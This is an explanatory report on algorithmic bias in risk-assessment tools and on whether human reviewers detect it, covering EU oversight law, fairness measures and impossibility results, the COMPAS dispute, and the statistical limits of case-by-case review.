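# Biased AI decisions against subgroups and whether human reviewers catch them

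## Biased decisions and the duty to review them

Courts, hospitals, employers and public agencies use AI systems, mostly statistical models that learned from past records, to help decide whom to release, whom to treat first, whom to interview and whose benefit claim to investigate. Such a model can be accurate overall and still treat one subgroup worse than the rest. A subgroup is any part of the population that shares a characteristic such as race, sex, age or nationality, or a combination of them. To address this, laws and policies commonly have a person review the model's output before it takes effect, with the power to reject it. Researchers can measure whether these reviewers notice biased advice and what they do when they notice it.

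From 2017, police officers in Durham, in north-east England, worked under an arrangement of this kind. Their force's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. An officer saw the category and then decided whether to charge the suspect or offer a place on Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme. HART is the model here, a procedure that turns recorded facts about a person into a prediction. The risk category works as a recommendation, and the officer is the reviewer, who sees it and can accept or change it. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation.

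*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, reports that Durham's officers frequently followed the tool and presents this as a classic case of deference to a machine. That may be right, but frequent agreement is weak evidence of deference, because officers who independently reach the same conclusions as a good model will also agree with it often. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to know what the officers would have decided without the score, or how often they follow it when it is wrong.

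### Four measures

From here on, a "biased recommendation" means AI advice that systematically treats a subgroup worse, by a stated measure, for reasons that do not justify the difference. The measure must be stated because a model can treat groups equally by one measure and unequally by another. Four measures are common, and all can be defined from one table of invented counts. Suppose a model like HART assesses 1,000 suspects from a single group, and the police later learn who reoffended.

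| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged as high risk | 210 | 140 | 350 |
| Model did not flag | 90 | 560 | 650 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

- The **base rate** is the share of the group in which the predicted outcome really occurs: 300 of 1,000, or 30%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share wrongly flagged among people for whom the outcome does not occur: 140 of 700, or 20%.
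- The **false negative rate** is the share the model misses among people for whom the outcome does occur: 90 of 300, or 30%.
- The **positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people for whom the outcome does occur: 210 of 350, or 60%.

These measures are easy to confuse because the same 140 wrongly flagged people make up 20% of those who stayed out of trouble and 40% of those the model flagged. The 20% matters to a suspect who was never going to reoffend, because it is their risk of being wrongly flagged. An officer dealing with a flagged suspect cares about the 40%, which is the chance that the flag is wrong. Claims of bias are based on comparing one of these measures across two subgroups, and when base rates differ, a model generally cannot equalise all of them at once.

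### Checking a case and checking a system

Human oversight means any arrangement in which people check an AI system, and it takes two forms. In case-by-case review, someone like the Durham officer looks at a recommendation about one person before it takes effect. In monitoring, someone collects the results of hundreds or thousands of cases, calculates rates like those above for each subgroup, and changes or withdraws the model if the rates are bad.

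The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight because a person can still step in before anyone is harmed. Monitoring comes too late for the people whose cases supplied the data. But a false positive rate is calculated across 700 people and doesn't appear in any single file, so an officer could handle every case conscientiously for a year and never see it.

Bias in the final decision can differ from bias in the model because a human reviewer makes choices in between. The reviewer can reduce the model's bias, pass it on unchanged, increase it, or make a biased decision from a fair recommendation. Testing the model alone cannot show which of these happens.

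### Three ways for review to fail

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other information contradicts it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes it as excessive and unjustified trust in a system's suggestions. The word "unjustified" is necessary because following good advice is not a bias. Psychologists documented automation bias in aviation before modern AI, and later work found it in medicine, personnel selection and public administration.

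In contrast, algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Selective adherence means following automated advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes, including stereotypes.

An invented example of a police force shows how each affects a decision. The example covers only people who would not reoffend, 100 citizens and 100 foreign nationals. The force's model wrongly flags 20 of the citizens and 30 of the foreign nationals as high risk, and nothing in their circumstances justifies the gap. In each subgroup, half of the wrongly flagged people have files that contain evidence of the mistake, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name. A developer later repairs the model so that it wrongly flags 20 people in each subgroup. The table shows how many of the 100 people in each subgroup four different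 officers wrongly treat as high risk.

| Officer | Biased model: citizens / foreign nationals | Repaired model: citizens / foreign nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the file of everyone flagged | 10 / 15 | 10 / 10 |
| Automation bias | 20 / 30 | 20 / 20 |
| Algorithm aversion | 25 / 35 | 25 / 35 |
| Selective adherence | 10 / 30 | 10 / 20 |

Even the careful officer does not remove the bias. Reading the files halves the errors in both subgroups and cuts the gap from ten people to five, but foreign nationals still receive wrong decisions one and a half times as often as citizens, the same ratio as before the review.

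The officer with automation bias accepts every flag, so the force's decisions reproduce the model's bias. With the repaired model, the decisions are even across subgroups, but this officer still lets through ten avoidable mistakes in each one.

The officer with algorithm aversion ignores the model and relies on a personal judgement that happens to be worse, wrongly picking out 25 citizens and 35 foreign nationals. The repair achieves nothing here, because the officer never uses the fairer advice. (If this officer's judgement were better than the model's, ignoring the model would be good sense and the label would not apply.)

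In the selective adherence row, the officer already thinks of foreign nationals as dangerous, so accepts flags on them without checking but reads the file when a flag on a citizen seems odd. This widens the biased model's gap from ten to twenty. The repaired model's recommendations are fair, but the officer's decisions are wrong twice as often for foreign nationals as for citizens. Because the officer has overridden 10 of 40 wrong flags, a supervisor could easily conclude that the review is active and independent. All ten overrides went to citizens, which the supervisor would see only by splitting them by subgroup.

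### What EU law requires

Two European provisions provide for human involvement in decisions of this kind. The older is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). As reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

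Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide for the public from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains that processing is automated when it takes place without human intervention. An organisation that has an employee make the final decision can therefore argue that Article 22 does not apply. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 contains no instructions on what the intervening person should look for and does not mention bias on that person's part. Police and criminal courts process data under a separate directive, so Article 22 matters more to lenders, employers and benefits offices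 than to custody desks.

Article 22 remains in force in the EU, but Articles 22A to 22D have replaced it in the United Kingdom. Wider changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed on their position.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes into much more detail. It covers "high-risk" systems, a category that takes in the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and also safety-related AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the current text. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, in order to prevent or minimise risks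 to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- "remain aware" of a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article names as automation bias, especially where the system gives recommendations for people to decide on;
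- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum may be exempt.

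Article 14 obliges the provider to make all this possible, but it does not oblige the reviewer to override anything, and awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that Article 14 is, to their knowledge, the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion or selective adherence. An officer like the one in the table's last row could be fully aware of the risk of over-reliance and cite ten overrides as proof.

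The Act also places duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor how the system operates, keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use of the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act. The Act therefore provides for both case-by-case review and monitoring.

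None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them days before that date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

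If a system is already on the market when the duties start, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. If even one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same unchanged model are exempt too. A private employer could therefore keep using an old recruitment model without ever coming under Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

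The same amendment removes one obstacle to monitoring. Comparing error rates by ethnicity requires data on people's ethnicity, which EU law protects strictly. A new Article 4a lets providers and deployers process such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. For deployers this is only a permission, as the article states that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

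### What the duties assume

Article 14 does not mention discrimination by name. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) infer from its purpose that the Act relies on reviewers to counteract unfair AI, because oversight exists to reduce risks to fundamental rights and freedom from discrimination is one of those rights. They concede that this may be a high expectation. In their example from border policing, AI systems analyse airline passenger records to pick out possible criminals, and police officers check the results before investigating anyone. One official reason for this check is that the officers can offset the system's bias.

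That reasoning assumes that reviewers can see bias. The officers could see it only if they knew that the system flags some nationalities too readily, or could work it out from the passengers in front of them. Corrêa and colleagues list lack of time and lack of knowledge among the standard objections to human oversight, and either would be enough to leave a biased pattern undetected.

The duties also assume that reviewers will act on the bias they see. They might not, because they rely too much on the system or, the EDPS adds, because they fear having to answer for overriding a system that later proves right. Some reviewers lack the power to act. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in place of teachers' predictions. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students were affected most. Ofqual's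 external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

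## How a model comes to treat groups differently

Much of the bias that reviewers are supposed to catch enters a model while developers are building it. To build a risk model, developers collect past cases, choose a recorded outcome for the model to predict (the label), and use software to find the combination of other recorded facts (the inputs) that best predicts it. Each step can disadvantage a subgroup without anyone intending it.

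### Where bias enters

Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their records show only whom the police arrested. Arrest is a proxy for crime, meaning a recorded variable that carries information about something not used or not measured. Suppose 40% of offenders in each of two districts reoffend, and the police arrest half of these reoffenders in one district and a quarter in the other. The recorded rates will be 20% and 10%, so a model that predicts arrests accurately will rate people from the first district as twice as risky, although people in both districts reoffend at the same rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this label bias and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair models. They cite evidence that US police are substantially more likely to arrest Black and Hispanic people who commit drug offences than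 White people who commit the same offences.

Sometimes the label is an earlier human decision. If a company trains a model to predict which applicants its recruiters shortlisted, and those recruiters marked down women with career breaks, the model will learn to do the same. It will also look accurate when the company tests it, because the company has no record of how the rejected women would have performed. Courts have a related problem, because they can observe whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge released that defendant. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can make a model overestimate or underestimate a subgroup's risk. If judges released only the least risky members of a subgroup, for example, the data would make the whole subgroup look safer than it is.

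A model can also be wrong about a group because the data include too few of its members. Software fits a model by reducing the total error across all the cases, so a group that supplies 2% of them has little influence on the result, and the model can be badly wrong about that group with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph and did worst on dark-skinned women, possibly because common sets of training photographs contained few of them. Similar errors can occur when a model is used somewhere other than where its data were collected. Developers built the Ohio Risk Assessment System using data on 452 Ohio defendants, and by 2018 courts across the United States were using it.

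Feedback can also lead a model to treat groups differently. If a police force sends patrols to the districts where its model predicts crime, officers will record more crime there because they are present to see it. The next version of the model learns from those records and predicts crime in the same districts, so the police keep patrolling them. An accidental difference in patrolling can persist this way even if the districts have identical crime rates.

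Finally, even a large and accurate dataset can produce a misleading model if the same fact predicts the outcome differently in different groups. A previous conviction might predict reoffending more strongly for men than for women. A single model fitted to both will give a conviction a weight between what would be right for men and what would be right for women, and if most of the cases are men, the weight will be close to the one for men.

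### Deleting race or sex

A model can still treat groups differently after race and sex are removed from its inputs, because other inputs can act as proxies for them. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write that criminal risk tools already leave out race. But the tools typically include age, and Black defendants in US data tend to be younger than White defendants. A postcode can be even more informative about race than age is. Removing every proxy is hardly possible, because nearly all the usual inputs correlate with group membership to some degree.

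Removing sex from a model's inputs can make its errors worse. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, and Broward County in Florida used a version that ignored sex. When Corbett-Davies and Goel compared scores with later arrests there, women with a score of seven had reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so the tool overstated women's risk by about two points. A court that detained everyone above a given score would have locked up some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. The maker, Northpointe, offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it. Wisconsin used sex-specific scoring, and its Supreme Court accepted this in 2016, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate.

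Including race can help for a similar reason. If a Black drug seller and a White drug seller have made the same number of sales, the Black seller is likely to have more arrests, so a model that cannot use race will rate that seller as the higher risk. A model given each person's race could learn that a drug arrest is weaker evidence about a Black defendant and give it less weight, but only if the label is sound. If the label is also drug arrests, the model will instead learn that Black defendants have more of them.

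Some inputs should be left out of a model. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives the example of two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future, but more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood as an input therefore makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

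One proposed rule is to drop an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it rises with the recorded outcome but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. Developers can check only how the input relates to the recorded outcome, because nobody records the true one. The same problem arises when developers predict medical spending as a proxy for medical need, as they did in one widely studied health-care model.

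### Why the measures conflict

Even if developers solved all of these problems, they would still have to decide which measure to equalise, because they usually cannot equalise them all. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows this with an identity that links the four measures from the previous section: the base rate (p), the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and the positive predictive value (PPV).

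To derive it, take a group of N people.

1. The group contains pN reoffenders. The model misses a share FNR of them, so it makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags.
2. Of all the flags, a share PPV is correct and a share 1 − PPV is wrong. For each correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags: pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people who do not reoffend, which is (1 − p)N. The N cancels.

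The result is:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are also the same. The first factor grows with the base rate, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. The next table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, each with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3. Group B has the same counts as the invented suspects in the previous section.

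| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Reoffended | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of those) | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| Did not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the model misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people in group A who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in the other group.

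Developers can close that gap only by creating another. They could hold the PPV at 60% and bring group A's false positive rate down to 20%, but the model would then miss 70% of group A's reoffenders instead of 30%. Or they could give both groups a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30%. A flag would then be right 78% of the time in group A and 60% of the time in group B, so an officer would have good reason to take a flag more seriously in group A.

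### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its reporters had matched the scores of people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 to their later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. The reporters counted a medium or high score (5 or above) as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They had two years of records for 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants.

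| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the two middle rows. Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as White defendants. Among those who were arrested again, White defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score.

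Northpointe replied that a tool is fair if its flags are equally reliable for each race, so the bottom row, which is close to equal, was the right one to compare. Other critics of ProPublica found that COMPAS had a related property called calibration, which means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group.

Both sets of figures could be right because they measure different things using the same counts. The identity also gives a rough idea of how much the base rates matter. Across all defendants, COMPAS had a PPV of 61% and a false negative rate of 37%. If it had achieved those figures for each race, the difference in base rates alone would have produced false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. Most of the gap that ProPublica found was therefore unavoidable for a tool with COMPAS's accuracy whose flags were equally reliable for both races, though this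 does not settle whether the gap was acceptable.

Some objections to ProPublica's work turned out to matter less. Chouldechova found a large gap between Black and White defendants even when she raised the cutoff for a flag above 5, which critics had thought was too low. The gap also persisted among defendants with few previous offences. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants before any adjustment, and 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

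According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica made an error over cutoff dates when assembling its data, which inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the base rates and predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica based its claim.

### The general theorem

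Chouldechova's identity applies to yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability between 0 and 1. They considered three conditions:

- Within each group, the scores are calibrated, so that of the people with a score of 0.3, for instance, 30% reoffend.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
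- People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts every case perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its reoffenders, and y the average score of everyone else in it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). One solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. In any other case, p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The last two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so p must be the same too.

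The second exception, equal base rates, does not guarantee useful scores. Giving everybody the same score would then meet all three conditions but give a judge no way to tell who is at higher risk, although better solutions may exist. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. These limits apply however the scores are produced, even if a judge assigns them by intuition.

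### Combined subgroups

A model can look fair when compared by race and when compared by sex, yet still treat a combination of the two badly. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model that flags all Black men, all White women and nobody else. It flags half of each race and half of each sex. The table below shows a milder version for 400 people who would not reoffend.

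| Wrongly flagged | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
| White | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
| Both races | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 80 of 400 |

Black men and White women have three times the false positive rate of everyone else. An auditor who compared only the totals by race and by sex would find a rate of 20% for each race and each sex, and might well approve the model.

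Checking every combination of characteristics soon becomes impractical, because the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no characteristic and reaches 262,144 with 18. An auditor also can't insist on equality for every conceivable group, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the audit to groups defined by simple rules about protected characteristics. They proved that even this search is as hard as a learning problem that no fast method can solve in every case.

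In practice, ordinary machine-learning techniques often find the group that a model treats worst. One team used them to train models on data about crime in US communities, and the models had roughly equal false positive rates across a very large set of subgroups defined using 18 characteristics. But simpler, common methods often equalise results for each characteristic separately while leaving substantial gaps for combinations of characteristics, according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

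### Do unequal error rates show unfair treatment?

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that ProPublica and Northpointe both relied on poor measures, and that a court should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as it can and apply the same threshold to everyone. This rule will normally produce unequal error rates across groups. For example, a court might use a model that correctly identifies whether each defendant has a 20% or a 60% risk of reoffending, and detain only the people at 60%.

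| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 20% risk (released) | 500 | 800 |
| People at 60% risk (detained) | 500 | 200 |
| Detained, among those who would not reoffend | 200 of 600 (33%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |
| Released, among those who would reoffend | 100 of 400 (25%) | 160 of 280 (57%) |

The court treats any two people with the same risk in the same way, but group A's false positive rate is three times the other group's. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Discrimination would show up at the margin, as a different threshold for each group, but an error rate averages over everyone, including people far from the threshold. The table shows more false positives in one group and more false negatives in the other, a pattern similar to the one ProPublica found.

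Forcing false positive rates to be equal can require a different risk threshold for each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending in Broward County and supposed that courts should detain defendants whose risk was at least 25%. The best way to equalise false positive rates would have been to lower the threshold to 17% for White defendants and raise it to 31% for Black defendants. The court would then have detained some White defendants at 20% risk and released some Black defendants at 30%. Black communities would have suffered some of the resulting violence, since most victims of violent crime know the offender.

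A group's false positive rate can also fall without the group being treated any better. If prosecutors began charging many more low-risk Black people with minor drug offences, and courts released them before trial, the false positive rate for Black defendants would go down, because the same number of wrongful detentions would be divided by a larger number of people.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues repeated the argument in a 2023 version of the paper. They acknowledge that researchers have become more aware of the weaknesses of formal fairness measures, but note that lawmakers are still drawn to them. A 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups.

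The argument is a good reason not to treat every gap in error rates as proof of discrimination, but the gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova points out that when a flag brings a harsher penalty, a difference in false positive rates leads directly to a difference in punishment. In her two-group case, if a flag added 12 months to a person's sentence, people who would never have reoffended would serve an average of 3.2 months more in group A than in group B.

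The argument itself can also be challenged, because it assumes that the measured risks are true. In the earlier example, the two groups had base rates of 50% and 30%. If 60% of each group really reoffended, but the police caught five in six reoffenders in the first group and half in the second, the records would show those same rates. A single threshold would then hold the more heavily policed group to a stricter standard, and the model would look accurate in every comparison with the arrest records. Even small errors may matter. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) cites an earlier finding that misclassification of 4% to 7% in arrest data could produce statistically significant bias against Black defendants in COMPAS.

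Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that label bias is a serious problem and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, where they think racial bias is smaller. The evidence for that is mixed. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined violent offences known to the police in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. For murder and rape, the police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested White offenders at higher rates, largely because arrest rates were lower in places where a larger share of offenders were Black. Arrest records for robbery and assault would therefore understate Black offending relative to White offending, the opposite of the drug pattern. Predicting violent arrests instead changes the bias but does not reliably remove it.

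*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) estimates the size of the problem for tools that rely on all kinds of arrest. The researchers calculated scores from four risk tools for people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. Among people of the same sex and similar age and arrest history, Black people scored higher than White people by 0.5% to 2.8% of each tool's full range. The researchers then used national surveys of victims and of drug and alcohol use to estimate how many offences had never led to an arrest, and added simulated offences to people's records to account for them. When they matched people on this fuller history, the gap grew to between 4.5% and 11.0% of the range.

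The larger figures depend on simulated crimes and on national arrest rates that may not fit one Texas county, so they are better evidence of the error's direction than of its exact size. A check against arrest records alone would have shown only the smaller gap.

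## What a reviewer can see one case at a time

ProPublica found the gaps in COMPAS's error rates by comparing thousands of defendants. A judge or caseworker who reviews a model's recommendations sees one file at a time, and the same bias may not be visible in any single file.

Suppose a file describes a man of 23 with two previous arrests, a pending theft charge and a high-risk score. The score is plausible because many people with that record do reoffend, but it would look just as plausible if the model overestimated the risk for everyone in his subgroup. In the earlier two-group example, the model wrongly flagged 233 of the 500 people in group A who would not reoffend, compared with the 100 it would have flagged at group B's rate. Nothing in a particular file shows that it is one of the extra 133. The excess is visible only in the total, so a reviewer can't find it by reading each file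 more carefully.

Reviewers never see the same person with a different race, though that comparison would help. Baum, Biewer and colleagues (2024), in *Taming the AI Monster*, imagine a university employee called Unica who checks the scores a model gives to applicants for a PhD programme. To discover that the model treats one applicant unfairly, she might need to compare that applicant with another who has just the right combination of grades and test results, and she can't count on such a person applying. The same problem arises when people make the decisions. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, point out that someone who sees an official being unfriendly to an immigrant may not know how that official treats everyone else.

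### How many cases reveal a gap

A reviewer could try to get round this by keeping a tally of each person's subgroup, the model's flag and what happened later. How long the tally must be depends on the size of the gap. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, gives a standard formula for comparing two rates, a and b, whose average is m. The number of people needed in each group is:

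n = [1.960 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

The value 1.960 sets the significance level at 5%, so if there were no real gap, the reviewer would wrongly conclude 5% of the time that there was one. The value 0.842 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a gap that really is this large.

For false positive rates of 47% and 20%, the formula gives (1.308 + 0.539)² / 0.0729, or about 47 people in each group. For rates of 30% and 20%, it gives about 294 in each group. These numbers include only people for whom the predicted outcome did not occur.

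Bail records give an idea of how quickly a judge might collect usable cases. In the US cases that *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) examines, judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 15% of those missed a court date. Of the defendants not released without bail, 45% eventually got out. Roughly 70 in every 100 defendants were therefore free before trial and came to court as required. For an illustrative judge who handles 500 defendants a year, that gives about 350 usable cases for checking a model that predicts missed court dates. The table shows how long the judge would need if one group is a small share of the caseload.

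| Group's share of the caseload | Usable cases a year | Time to reach 47 | Time to reach 294 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70 | 8 months | 4 years |
| 10% | 35 | 16 months | 8 years |
| 2% | 7 | 7 years | 42 years |

These times are somewhat too long, because the formula is for two groups of equal size. A judge with many other defendants for comparison needs fewer people from the small group. For a group that is 10% of the caseload, a version of the formula for unequal groups gives 24 people for the large gap, which would take about eight months, and 155 for the smaller one, which would take about four and a half years. For a 2% group, the times are three years and twenty years. The developer would also have to leave the model unchanged throughout.

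Few reviewers keep such a tally, so most would rely on a general impression. Jakob and colleagues tested how accurate these impressions are. They taught volunteers a simple rule for deciding who deserved a pay rise, then showed them 256 decisions by a panel of supervisors, each shown with the employee's scores, name and portrait. Afterwards the volunteers rated how often the panel had refused deserving women and deserving men, from 0 (never) to 6 (always).

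| Panel's decisions | Deserving women refused | Deserving men refused | Average rating for women | Average rating for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against women | 32 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Biased against men | 0 of 64 | 32 of 64 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Not biased by sex | 24 of 64 | 24 of 64 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

The volunteers noticed the direction of the bias in the first two rows. But they rated an equally large bias as much smaller when it went against men, and they reported some bias against women when there was none. Their impressions mixed what they had seen with what they expected to see. The conditions were also favourable, with a known rule and a gap of 50 percentage points.

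### Outcomes that nobody observes

The bail calculation did not account for the feedback that reviewers lack. A judge never learns whether a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble. This is the selective labels problem, which can also distort a model's training data.

Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, studied 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of the defendants who were refused bail failed to appear in court, typically because of something extreme such as an escape or a death. Jails bring detained defendants to court, so this figure doesn't show what they would have done if free. To train a model on these records, a developer has to make an assumption about that, such as that all of them would have appeared or that none would. Steging and Zbiegień tried five such approaches, all based on assumptions that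 nobody can verify. The choice of approach sometimes changed the predictions more than switching to a different type of model did.

The missing outcomes can mislead a reviewer. If a judge in the two-group example detained everyone the model flagged, nobody could tell which of them would not have reoffended. The judge would see outcomes only for the unflagged people, of whom 36% in group A and 14% in group B would reoffend. A sensible judge might conclude that the model flagged too few people in group A, even though it wrongly flags people in that group more often.

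*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, argues that the problem is less serious than it looks, because judges want to know how likely a person is to commit violence if released, and the records of released defendants are evidence of that. The paper accepts that released defendants are probably a lower-risk group. But it cites a study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, which used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges and found that releasing defendants on the borderline of detention raised violent crime by only about 0.5 percentage points.

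That is a reasonable reply for researchers, who can compare strict judges with lenient ones across a whole court system. A single judge can't make that comparison because they have only their own record of releases and detentions. Researchers still face part of the problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

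### Hits and false alarms

Even when a file contains a sign of unfairness, the sign is usually ambiguous. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing the reviewer's task with signal detection theory. The theory distinguishes a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell unfair outputs from fair ones, from their response threshold, which is how much evidence they need before objecting.

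An objection to an unfair output is a hit, and an objection to a fair one is a false alarm. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are unfair, and a reviewer catches 70% of those but also objects to 20% of the fair ones. Out of 1,000 outputs:

| | Unfair outputs | Fair outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer objects | 35 | 190 | 225 |
| Reviewer accepts | 15 | 760 | 775 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

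Only 35 of the 225 objections, or about 16%, are right, even though the reviewer isn't especially careless. Fair outputs are so much more common than unfair ones that even a modest rate of false alarms produces far more wrong objections than right ones.

The reviewer could demand more evidence before objecting, but would then miss more of the unfair outputs. How many more depends on the reviewer's sensitivity, which psychologists calculate as z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area below it. For this reviewer, sensitivity is 0.52 − (−0.84), or about 1.37. If the reviewer raised the threshold until only 5% of fair outputs drew an objection, the hit rate would drop to 39%, and 29% of objections would be right. For half of the objections to be right, the reviewer would have to let through about 86% of the unfair outputs.

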